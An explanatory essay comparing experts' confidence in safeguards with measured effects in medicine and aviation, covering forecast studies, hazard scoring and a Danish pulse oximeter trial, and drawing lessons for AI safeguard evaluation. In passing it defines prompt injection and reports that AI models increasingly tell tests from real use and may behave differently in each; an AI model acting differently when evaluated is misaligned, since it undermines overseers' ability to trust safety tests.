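# Expert Confidence and Measured Risk Reduction: Evidence from Medicine and Aviation, and What It Implies for AI Safeguards

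## Why confidence in a safeguard can differ from its effect

A safeguard is any device, procedure, training or rule meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm. Hospitals and airlines rely on many safeguards, such as a monitor that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen drops, a checklist that a surgical team reads aloud before the first incision, a cockpit warning of high ground ahead, and a simulator session on recovering from a stall. A safeguard's *perceived effectiveness* is how much practitioners or experts believe it reduces harm. Its *demonstrated effectiveness* is the reduction in harm that researchers find when they compare results with and without it.

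When experts are confident that a safeguard works, how often do measurements show that it does? Medicine and aviation offer evidence because people in both fields have used safeguards for decades and have sometimes measured the results. The question now also matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), where experts already rank safeguards, many of which nobody has tested in deployment. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) recorded the perceived effectiveness of 27 such measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and called for evidence on their actual effectiveness.

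*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found too little evidence to tell how far safeguards reduce AI risks in real-world conditions. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench a measure that does nothing, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. Expert opinion is an obvious fallback, and its record in older fields gives some idea of how far to trust it.

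The record does not give a simple percentage for how often confident experts are right about a safeguard. Researchers choose which safeguards to test, and they may well prefer the disputed or expensive ones. Famous failures and successes show that confident experts can be wrong or right, but those cases are not a fair sample of all safeguards.

### What researchers count, and what they compare

An *outcome measure* counts the harm itself, such as deaths, strokes or fatal accidents. A *proxy measure* tracks something easier to count that people assume will move with the harm, such as alarms raised or rules followed. In medicine, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US medical research agency, defines a clinical outcome as one that describes or reflects how a person "feels, functions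 or survives". A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that researchers expect to predict the benefit patients care about, without measuring it directly.

Medicine grades its proxies more carefully than most other fields do. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group classifies surrogates by the strength of the evidence that they predict benefit to patients. A "validated" surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that a change in it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough clinical data, and a "candidate" is still under evaluation. US regulators may approve a drug for a serious disease based on a reasonably likely surrogate, but they have required further trials after the drug reaches the market.

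A safeguard can improve a proxy without reducing the harm, because preventing the harm also depends on other conditions. An alarm prevents a death only if the patient was in danger, someone responded in time, a remedy existed and the remedy did no damage of its own. In a large Danish trial of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, staff detected far more episodes of low oxygen in the monitored patients, but the overall rate of complications after surgery did not fall.

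Much of the evidence on AI safeguards also consists of proxies. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the success rate of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. By developers' own figures, the share of these attacks that succeed within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though it remained relatively high. These figures are useful for judging how well models resist the attacks that testers tried, but they do not count people defrauded or systems damaged. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) more broadly criticizes the standard tests that developers use to score models for safety because they do not put probabilities on real-world hazards, so a better score cannot be converted into a smaller chance of harm.

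Researchers also need something to compare their counts with. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the safeguard, so the groups differ only by the safeguard and by luck. With enough participants, the luck mostly evens out. An *observational comparison* compares groups or periods that chance did not assign and that may differ in other ways. Suppose a hospital buys new monitors after an unusually bad year. Deaths will probably fall the next year whether or not the monitors help, because an unusually bad year is partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat. In aviation, new safety equipment often arrives on new aircraft, which also have newer engines and crews with more recent training, so a drop in accidents could come from any of these.

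Observational comparisons can reveal a very large effect despite a lot of noise, and they are usually the only evidence available when the harm is a plane crash. But an effect size estimated this way deserves less trust than the same figure from a good trial.

Even a sound comparison measures a safeguard's effect only under particular conditions. A checklist may work well when a trained team reads out every item, but much less well when a tired team ticks the boxes from memory. The *execution gap* is the difference between a safeguard's effect when people carry it out as designed and its effect in ordinary use. An expert who imagines a well-run version may disagree with a researcher who measures an ordinary one, without either having made a mistake.

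### Right about the size, or right about the order

Experts' estimates can be accurate in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely the estimates match the true size of effects. *Ranking accuracy* is how well they order safeguards from most to least effective, even if the sizes are wrong. Here are five imaginary safeguards with their true effects and two experts' estimates, all as percentage reductions in risk. A negative number means the safeguard increases risk.

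| Safeguard | True reduction | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 12 | 52 | 12 |

Expert A overestimates all five safeguards by 40 points but ranks them correctly. Expert B's average estimate is correct because the overestimates and underestimates cancel, and B's individual errors are also smaller than A's, averaging 20 points. But B ranks the safeguards poorly. Of the ten possible pairs, B orders only two correctly, ties two and reverses six.

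Suppose a regulator can fund only one safeguard. If it follows A's advice, it picks safeguard 1 and cuts the risk by 40%. If it follows B's advice, it has to choose between safeguards 3 and 5, which B rates equally, and one of them increases the risk. A survey meant to rank safeguards therefore needs experts to get the order right, and evidence that they overestimate effects does not by itself discredit their rankings.

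A correct ranking is enough to choose among safeguards, but not to decide whether one is worth having at all. Suppose the regulator will require any safeguard that cuts risk by at least 25%. On A's estimates all five qualify, including one that does nothing and one that does harm, but only safeguard 1 actually meets that threshold. To make this decision well, the regulator needs a reasonable estimate of how much each safeguard changes risk, or at least of whether it lowers or raises it.

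Forecasters can be better at one of the two skills without being better at the other, in real studies as well as in made-up tables. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 treatments, some of them payments and some psychological, would change people's effort at a task. The experts as a group did better than the non-experts, except when accuracy meant putting the treatments in order. The experts' mean forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. That is encouraging for surveys, but averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, so the mean forecast of a whole panel of Expert As would still be 40 points too high. Effort at a task also differs greatly from plane crashes, since a researcher can measure it many times in an afternoon.

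### How little one career reveals about a rare harm

Serious harms in medicine and aviation are often rare, which limits what people can learn about safeguards by using them. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 procedure in 10,000 and a safeguard halves that risk. A clinician who does 500 procedures a year will do 20,000 in a 40-year career. She should expect two of these events without the safeguard and one with it, so even this large reduction in risk would be hard to notice from her own experience.

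Chance can easily obscure a difference that small. If the events are independent, a clinician who never uses the safeguard has about a 14% chance of finishing her career without a bad event, and one who always uses it has about a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If two such clinicians are compared at retirement, there is about a 39% chance that the one who used the safeguard will have had at least as many bad events as the one who did not.

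Apparent rescues, on the other hand, are common and easy to remember. Suppose the safeguard is a monitor whose alarm sounds in 1 procedure in 100. Our clinician hears it five times a year, or 200 times in her career. Each time she checks the patient, perhaps changes something, and nearly always sees the patient recover. On the numbers above, the monitor prevented harm in one of those 200 cases. In almost all the others the patient would have been fine anyway, but she can't see what would have happened without the alarm, so each case can feel like a disaster averted. Harm caused by the safeguard is just as hard to spot if it slightly raises the rate of a complication that some patients suffer anyway.

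Rare harm can also lead people to underrate a safeguard. A driver who leaves the seat belt off gets home unhurt on nearly every trip and saves a little effort each time. Repeated experience like this makes an effective safeguard seem like a nuisance. So practitioners don't always overrate safeguards. They may do so when they see frequent alarms, but underrate a safeguard when they see nothing happen.

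Pooling experience helps, but it takes many people. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 470,000 procedures in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the halving in this example. One clinician would need nearly 1,900 years to perform them all. Proxy measures are appealing largely because they can give an answer with a few hundred patients.

Whole industries face the same difficulty. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) points out that organisations in nuclear power and aviation investigate accidents in great detail but have few to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) observes that airlines that rely mainly on accidents for lessons have less to learn from as they get better at preventing them. One remedy the foundation takes from *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is to treat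 each event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. A good investigation can reveal an unforeseen hazard and how a particular safeguard failed, but it cannot show how often the safeguard succeeds, because investigators seldom examine flights on which it did.

According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people respond to the uncertainty around rare events by thinking wishfully, relying on prior beliefs and searching for more data, among other reactions. They are unlikely to learn if they think they have nothing to learn. Individuals and organisations can still benefit from an active effort to learn from rare events, but they seldom do so effectively.

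### When expert judgement deserves trust

Experience can still produce real skill, and the best-known account of when it does is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions fast and was inclined to admire experts, whereas Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and was not. After several years of comparing notes, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can observe are reliably connected with what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

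Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they recognise an infection in an infant before the blood test comes back positive. Forecasters of distant political events meet neither, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which highly educated experts predicted such events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's later *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

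Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease, and each case made him more confident in his judgment.

Confidence is a poor guide, because people cannot tell whether their own judgement came from skill or from a rough mental shortcut. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. He and Klein add that people feel confident when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. Experts who express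 great confidence in a survey may therefore have good reason for their certainty, or they may just have heard the same plausible story many times.

Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals tend to have expertise in some of their tasks and not others. Physicians and nurses appear both on a list of occupations with proven expertise and on a list of those without it. An anaesthetist who judges that a patient is in trouble learns within minutes whether she was right, but she may never learn whether she was right that a monitor lowers the death rate across a hundred thousand patients. She may be equally confident in both judgements, but she has the practice that Kahneman and Klein require only for the one about the patient.

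Their conditions concern intuition, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, but an expert filling in a questionnaire may have more than intuition to draw on. She may know of a trial, or be able to reason from physics, as a fire engineer can when calculating how long a door will hold back flames without having watched that door burn. The weight given to her opinion should then depend on that evidence or reasoning. The two conditions are the right test when she has only experience to rely on.

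Some work on AI safeguards gives quick feedback on whether a judgment was right, and some does not. A security tester who attacks a content filter learns within seconds whether the attack got through, and after thousands of attempts may be a good judge of which filter is hardest to break. This feedback can still mislead, since Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. The tester has had no comparable practice in judging whether an incident-reporting rule would make a large-scale disaster less likely.

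## Clinicians' estimates and trial forecasts compared with results

### Estimates of effects already known

Researchers have measured how well many common treatments work, so clinicians' estimates can be checked against the results. In *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests*, Hoffmann and Del Mar (2017) gathered every study they could find that had asked clinicians for such estimates. The 48 studies covered 13,011 clinicians. Twenty studies dealt with treatments, 20 with medical imaging and eight with screening.

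The correct answers in each study came from the evidence of the time. For each benefit or harm, Hoffmann and Del Mar asked whether most participants had estimated it correctly. Most had for only 3 of 28 benefits (11%) and 9 of 69 harms (13%). This standard is demanding, because a benefit that 45% of clinicians estimate correctly still counts as a miss. The percentages are shares of outcomes, so they don't mean that only one clinician in eight or nine knew the answer.

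The errors were more often optimistic than pessimistic. Where the studies recorded a direction, most participants overestimated 7 of 22 benefits and underestimated 2, while they underestimated 20 of 58 harms and overestimated 3. O'Reilly's *Clinicians often misestimate interventions' harms, benefits* reports that more than 60% of clinicians overestimated how much antibiotics relieve the pain of tonsillitis, and more than 90% underestimated the risk of fatal cancer from a bone scan. For over half of the outcomes, however, there was no majority of either overestimates or underestimates.

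The Rheumatologist, a medical magazine, lists the three benefits that most clinicians estimated correctly: the reduction in strokes from aspirin in patients with an irregular heartbeat, the reduction in heart attacks and similar events from statins, and the reduction in breast cancer deaths from mammography. All three measures are safeguards, but they are also among the most studied and publicised in medicine, which probably explains the accurate estimates better than any special insight into prevention.

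These studies test calibration and knowledge of published evidence, not ranking accuracy. A doctor who had read the right paper the week before would score perfectly, even if she could not predict the result of a trial still under way. Poor scores are therefore only indirect evidence about foresight. However, Hoffmann and Del Mar suggest that one cause of poor scores may be that clinicians think too much about how a treatment ought to work in the body and too little about what trials found. That habit would also lead them to expect too much of an untested treatment with a convincing mechanism.

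### What investigators assume when they plan a trial

An expert who rates an untested safeguard has no published result to recall, so the closest match in medicine is a forecast made before a trial reports. Investigators make such forecasts when they design a trial, because they have to state how large an effect they are planning for to calculate how many patients they need. Anyone can later compare that figure with the result.

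Cancer trials usually express the effect of a new treatment as a hazard ratio, which is the rate of deaths or relapses in the group given the treatment divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.60 means the treatment cut the rate by 40%, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference.

*Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) examined 359 consecutive large trials by cancer research groups that the US National Cancer Institute sponsors. The effect matched what the researchers had expected in only 17% of the trials. In trials with conclusive results, expected and observed effect ratios typically differed by a factor of 1.34, with researchers expecting too much benefit. In inconclusive trials, the factor was 1.86. If investigators planned for a hazard ratio of 0.60, a 40% reduction, an error of 1.34 would mean an observed ratio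 of about 0.80, a 20% reduction. An error of 1.86 would mean an observed ratio of about 1.12, and the new treatment would look slightly worse than the old one.

Gan, You and colleagues (2012), in *Assumptions of expected benefits in randomized phase III trials evaluating systemic treatments for cancer*, found that investigators also tended to overestimate benefits in 253 published trials. The proportional benefit was typically 13 percentage points smaller than expected. In trials that aimed to lengthen survival or delay relapse, the gain was about 1.4 months shorter than expected. The gap did not depend on the year, the type of cancer or whether a company funded the trial. Of the 253 trials, 62.5% were negative.

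Some of this gap would appear even if no investigator were over-optimistic. Treatments usually reach large trials because they did well in small ones, and good results in small trials are often partly luck, which the large trial does not repeat. A trial's planned effect also depends on more than what its investigators believe. Assuming a larger effect allows a smaller trial, and Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* that a team may choose an implausible figure because it is realistic about how few patients it can recruit.

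Two papers from 2025 show a smaller and less consistent gap. *Expected versus observed effect sizes for survival endpoints in phase 3 oncology trials* (2025) covers 111 trials that ten leading journals published in 2023. On average, the investigators planned for a hazard ratio of 0.66 and observed 0.72, so they expected a 34% reduction in the hazard and got 28%. Of 143 results, 57% were weaker than planned. The share was 70% in the five less prominent journals, which leaves 23 of 59 results, or 39%, in the five most prominent. Editors of the top journals probably favour striking results, and a doctor who read only those journals would conclude that investigators, if anything, underestimate treatment effects.

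*Effect size estimation in cooperative group and industry sponsored phase 3 oncology trials* (2025) covers 385 trials and found that over-optimistic assumptions were common in trials run by cooperative groups (research networks of hospitals) but uncommon in trials sponsored by companies. Gan and colleagues, however, found no difference by funding. Only 10% of the trials gave a justification for their sample size, so it is hard to tell which planned effects reflected what anyone really believed.

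These four studies test calibration but not ranking accuracy. They show that investigators tend to plan for larger effects than their trials find, by an amount that varies considerably between samples.

### Asking for a probability before the result

Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University has avoided the problem with planned effects by asking people directly how likely a trial is to succeed. Success here means a statistically significant result favouring the new treatment on the trial's main outcome.

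The group scores the answers in two ways. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the trial succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better and confident errors are penalized heavily. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 without knowing anything. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, measures how well the forecasts rank the trials. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful trial received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the Brier score mixes calibration and ranking, the researchers also compare forecasts directly with how often trials succeeded.

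In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2021), 137 cancer specialists each gave forecasts for five ongoing trials in their own subspecialty. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the principal investigators (the people in charge) of 4,443 newly registered trials of all kinds. They received forecasts from 740, and 104 of those investigators' trials had reported their main outcome when the analysis began. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) recruited 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to forecast 25 trials. A randomly chosen group of these specialists first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been.

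| Forecasters | Study | Brier score (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | – | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Oncologists, individually | Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Same oncologists, pooled | Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Investigators, on their own trials | Benjamin, Hey and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Cancer specialists, no training | Doussau and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.70 |
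| Cancer specialists, after training | Doussau and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The forecasts of the oncologists in the first study averaged 34%, close to the 40% of trials that succeeded. But the oncologists could not tell which trials would succeed, and their individual Brier scores were worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have produced. Pooling their forecasts improved the Brier score somewhat but did not improve the ranking of trials. An AUC of 0.43 is nominally worse than guessing, though with so few trials the difference is probably due to chance.

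The principal investigators showed nearly the opposite pattern. Their forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 60% when only 43% of the trials succeeded. More than a fifth of the investigators put the chance of success at 90% or higher, although Benjamin, Hey and colleagues note that a typical trial has only an 80% chance of a significant result even when the treatment works as well as planned. Yet the investigators ranked the trials fairly well by likelihood of success. Their ranking would have helped someone choose which of these trials to back, as long as that person did not rely on the percentages themselves.

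The comparison between the two groups is not quite fair. The investigators' trials ranged from early drug studies to supplements and behavioural programmes, and it is easier to tell likely successes from likely failures in such a mixed collection than in a handful of late-stage trials in one kind of cancer. The investigators also had inside knowledge of their own trials. Only 17% of those invited replied, they had no reward for accuracy, and some may have felt obliged to sound hopeful.

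The investigators were much worse at predicting whether their trials would run as planned, even though they had more control over recruitment and schedules than over biology. On average they gave a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, and 43% of trials did. They gave a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% did. They were also poor at distinguishing the trials that would meet these targets from those that wouldn't, with AUCs of 0.64 for recruitment and 0.55 for timing, where 0.5 is chance. An expert rating a safeguard likewise has to judge both whether it would work if carried out as planned and whether it will be.

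Doussau and colleagues reported the most favourable result. Their specialists beat a constant 50% forecast, ranked trials about as well as the investigators had, and were well calibrated. Doussau and colleagues describe this ability as unexpected, given their group's earlier findings. The training made no detectable difference, which is not very surprising after only five practice cases.

One panel of cancer specialists may have done well where another had failed because the cancers and the treatments in development at the time were different. Chance may also explain much of the difference. The 148 specialists made 1,217 forecasts, but about only 25 trials, and specialists who read the same journals tend to be right or wrong together. Adding more specialists therefore does little to make up for the small number of trials.

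Neurologists were poorly calibrated. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response for 3 neurology randomized trials* (Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues, 2020), 71 experts forecast the results of three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Each expert gave a range that they were 95% sure would contain the result, but the range contained it for only 44% of them. Their pooled forecasts were clearly worse than a noncommittal forecast for the stroke trial and about equal to it for the other two. Experts who were helping to run the trials were no less accurate than outsiders, which counts against the idea that personal involvement causes the overconfidence. Three trials are too few to test whether experts can rank trials by their likelihood of success.

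Specialists' forecasts about single patients look better than forecasts of trial results. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists predicted how long each of 102 patients with incurable cancer would live. Half of the patients lived at least as long as predicted, as good calibration requires, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of survival times was 0.60. Individual predictions were still imprecise. Oncologists get regular feedback on such predictions, whereas few people forecast enough trials to learn from the results.

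### How often new treatments win

A forecaster who knows nothing about a particular treatment can still consider how new treatments usually fare. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) studied this in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, a review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. Because journals are more likely to publish favourable trials, the review included only complete series of trials registered at or before their start, whether or not the results were published. It covered 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients.

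Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better. The average hazard or odds ratio on the main outcome was 0.91, a reduction of about 9%. This is much smaller than the 34% that investigators had planned for in the cancer trials published in 2023, although leading journals had selected those trials. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

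Experts find it hard to forecast more accurately than this base rate. In the study of 137 oncologists, a simple algorithm trained on past success rates had a Brier score of 0.19, better than the specialists' individual or pooled forecasts. In the principal investigators' trials, the base rate of success was close to 50%, so using it was no better than an uninformative guess, and the investigators did no better.

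The near-even split also reflects which treatments get tested. Doctors can ethically randomize patients only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Ideas that experts confidently reject seldom reach a large trial, and a treatment with an obvious, dramatic benefit may not need one. The trials in these forecasting studies were therefore mostly close calls. Experts who cannot rank close calls may still separate promising ideas from hopeless ones well, and a survey that includes both could make better use of what they know.

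The base rate also depends on who funds the trial. The Cochrane review cites earlier work which found that 56% of published trials sponsored by governments or charities favoured the new treatment, compared with 74% of those sponsored by companies. Companies may choose stronger candidates to test, or weaker treatments to compare them with. A forecaster needs to know which group of past cases a new case belongs to, and a new kind of safeguard may not belong to any.

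### Forecasts outside medicine, and by AI models

Social scientists have collected many more forecasts than medical researchers have. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website where researchers gather predictions before they have results. There were 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare them with. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, as is common, but the average forecast was still "quite predictive" of the actual effect, which suggests that larger predictions tended to go with larger effects. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

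DellaVigna and Pope's experiment is the closest to a survey of safeguards, because every expert judged the same set of treatments. The correlation between the average expert forecast and the results was 0.77. This mainly shows how well the experts ranked the treatments, since overestimating every effect by the same amount would not lower the correlation.

Experts can also predict the size of effects much better than the public. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy, and the economists were far more accurate. But none of this work deals with rare harms.

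Researchers now put similar questions to AI models. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests calibration by asking models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges met that standard on average and were wider for results that were harder to predict. The paper also finds that a funder selecting the most promising tenth of projects would change between 21% and 40% of its selections if it ranked projects by the top of each range, the best plausible result, instead of by the average forecast. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore give different rankings if one considers the likely effect and the other the best plausible case.

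A model can also seem to predict treatment effects reasonably well without being able to judge the treatments themselves. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) examines one such model, trained on registered clinical trials. Its score on new trials was 0.30 when the researchers hid all information about the treatment and 0.21 when they included it. They attribute most of the drop to the way the model encoded text and conclude that it had no detectable skill at judging treatments. It had learned from other features, especially the outcome each trial measured, since some outcomes are easier to improve than others.

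Human forecasters may do this as well. An investigator who knows that her trial has an easy target can rightly give it a high chance of success without knowing much about the treatment. The AUC of 0.76 for principal investigators could come partly from such knowledge, and the study cannot separate it from knowledge of the treatment. The forecasts are harder to interpret because success is usually defined as yes or no. *CT Open* (2026), a live platform for predicting trial outcomes, also counts an outcome as met if the improvement over the control group is statistically significant. Significance depends on the size of the trial as well as the size of the improvement, so a huge trial of a trivial improvement can pass where a small trial of a valuable one fails. A ranking by chance of success may therefore differ from a ranking by benefit.

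### Hospital teams that score hazards

Some hospitals ask their staff to rank hazards before anyone is hurt. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a method widely used in aerospace and car-making, a team maps the steps of a process and lists the ways each could go wrong. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe, how probable and how hard to detect it would be. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the team deals with the highest numbers first. The method ranks safeguards only indirectly, but the team uses the hazard ranking to decide where to put them.

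In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested the method with two teams in two English teaching hospitals. Both teams analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that staff have to monitor in the patient's blood. The teams agreed on the main steps of the process, and a researcher who shadowed staff on the wards recorded the same steps. But a consultant from outside the teams thought that some failures deserved a much higher score and that the teams had overlooked important ones, such as not checking for allergies.

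The researchers then compared the analysis with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type of failure in the reports, which neither team had listed. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment of lung radiotherapy at a UK center* describes a similar check on radiotherapy, in which the local analysis had not covered 13 of 38 incidents.

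The antibiotic teams' probability scores for the failures they did foresee were only weakly related to how often staff reported those failures. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also predicted more serious injuries than the reports described, since every reported incident had caused minor harm or none.

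This is weak evidence that the teams had the sizes wrong, because an incident database contains only what staff notice and report. The 22 reports in three years could easily be a fraction of the true number. The evidence that the teams' ranking was wrong is weaker still. Shebl and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability between the teams' scores and those in the database. Neither was statistically significant, but with so few incidents, even a fairly good ranking could have produced a non-significant result.

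The arithmetic is a more certain problem. The scores only rank failures, so an 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying such numbers has no clear meaning. For example, a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection has the same priority number, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the first failure's number rises to 256 and the second's to only 216. A slight change in one person's severity scores can therefore reorder the list even when the team has learned nothing new about the hazards.

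## Randomised trials of medical devices meant to prevent harm

Forecasts and hazard scores record what experts expect of a safeguard, but researchers seldom also test its effect in a trial involving the same experts. One exception is a Danish trial of the pulse oximeter that Jakob Trier Moller and his colleagues published in 1993. They counted complications and deaths among 20,802 surgical patients monitored with or without the device, and asked the anaesthetists who had used it whether it had helped.

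### What anaesthetists believed about the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the arteries are carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and tracks the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from blood low in oxygen. Before oximeters reached operating theatres in the mid-1980s, anaesthetists could suspect low oxygen from bluish skin or nails, but to confirm it they had to send blood to a laboratory and wait about half an hour.

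Anaesthetists adopted the pulse oximeter before anyone had run a large trial. The American Society of Anesthesiologists encouraged its use in 1986 and made it compulsory in 1989 (Eichhorn, 2020, *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*). In 1991, Duncan and Cohen remarked in *Pulse oximetry and capnography in anaesthetic practice* that their colleagues had responded so enthusiastically that a reliable controlled study was hard to imagine. Priano was one of the few who objected, complaining in *PACU Oximeters Criticized* (1990) that compulsory oximetry hid incompetence and left trainees dependent on monitors.

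Reviews of malpractice claims quantify this confidence. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists read the files of 1,175 closed claims and judged that extra monitors could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries and deaths in the files with enough detail. They thought an oximeter combined with a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could have prevented 93% of these preventable cases, or about 29% of all cases with enough detail. In *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), which covered only injuries from breathing problems, the share judged preventable with better monitoring was 72%.

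The reviewers knew how each case had ended, and knowing the outcome affects judgement. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) describes an experiment in which 112 reviewers judged cases, some of which had their outcomes changed from temporary to permanent injury or the reverse. Reviewers were much more likely to call the same care inappropriate when they read that the injury was permanent. Related research found that reviewers agreed poorly on whether a monitor would have prevented the injury in a particular case. The claims reviews are therefore weak evidence of how well oximeters prevented injuries, though they are good evidence of what anaesthetists believed.

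### What the Danish trial found

The trial ran in five anaesthesia departments. Operating theatres were randomly assigned to use an oximeter or not after staff had put patients on the theatres' lists, and staff drew envelopes to assign emergency cases. Monitoring continued in the recovery room. The anaesthetists knew which patients had an oximeter, since they had to respond to it, but the staff who looked for complications up to a week after surgery did not.

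| Result | With oximeter (10,312 patients) | Without oximeter (10,490 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Signs of poor blood supply to the heart during surgery | 12 patients | 26 patients |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Died, possibly because of the anaesthetic | 3 patients | 4 patients |

Staff diagnosed low oxygen about 19 times as often with the oximeter. They responded by giving more oxygen and more often giving a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. But complications did not become less common. The rate was slightly higher in the monitored group, a difference that could be due to chance.

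The 19-fold difference is in how often staff detected low oxygen, so it doesn't show how often low oxygen occurred. A smaller trial by the same researchers measured this by attaching oximeters to every patient and hiding the readings from staff in one group. In the recovery room, low oxygen was between 1.5 and 3 times less common when staff could see the readings. The device therefore prevented episodes of low oxygen, but most of those episodes were probably too mild or brief to cause a complication.

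The one encouraging clinical result was that signs of poor blood supply to the heart fell from 26 patients to 12. In a single comparison, chance would produce a difference this large less than 3% of the time, but the researchers compared many outcomes. These signs are also a proxy for heart attacks, which did not become detectably rarer.

In the trial's questionnaire, 80% of the anaesthetists nevertheless said they felt more secure when using the device, and 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event or complication. Of the 104 surveyed, 92% thought that oximetry during surgery and recovery improved safety, and only one reported having felt falsely reassured by the device.

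In *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, a Cochrane review, Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) assessed this trial and four smaller ones. They found no evidence that oximetry changes how patients fare after an anaesthetic and called its value "questionable". They noted that this result conflicted with what most anaesthetists believed. Manufacturers had supported most of the trials, usually by lending equipment, so any resulting bias would probably have favoured the device.

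All five trials took place in Denmark or the United States, where standards of care were already high. Pedersen and colleagues think oximeters may do more good where care is poorer. They found no randomised trial published after 2006 and doubt there will be another large one, because many anaesthetists will no longer work without an oximeter.

### Was the trial too small?

Defenders of monitoring reply that the disasters it is meant to prevent are too rare for any trial to measure. Eichhorn, who helped write the American standards, says specialists recognised this in the late 1980s. He adds that leaving a control group without safety monitoring would be unethical and that patients could not give informed consent to it. The Danish researchers did withhold one monitor from about half of their patients, but not the whole set of precautions Eichhorn had in mind.

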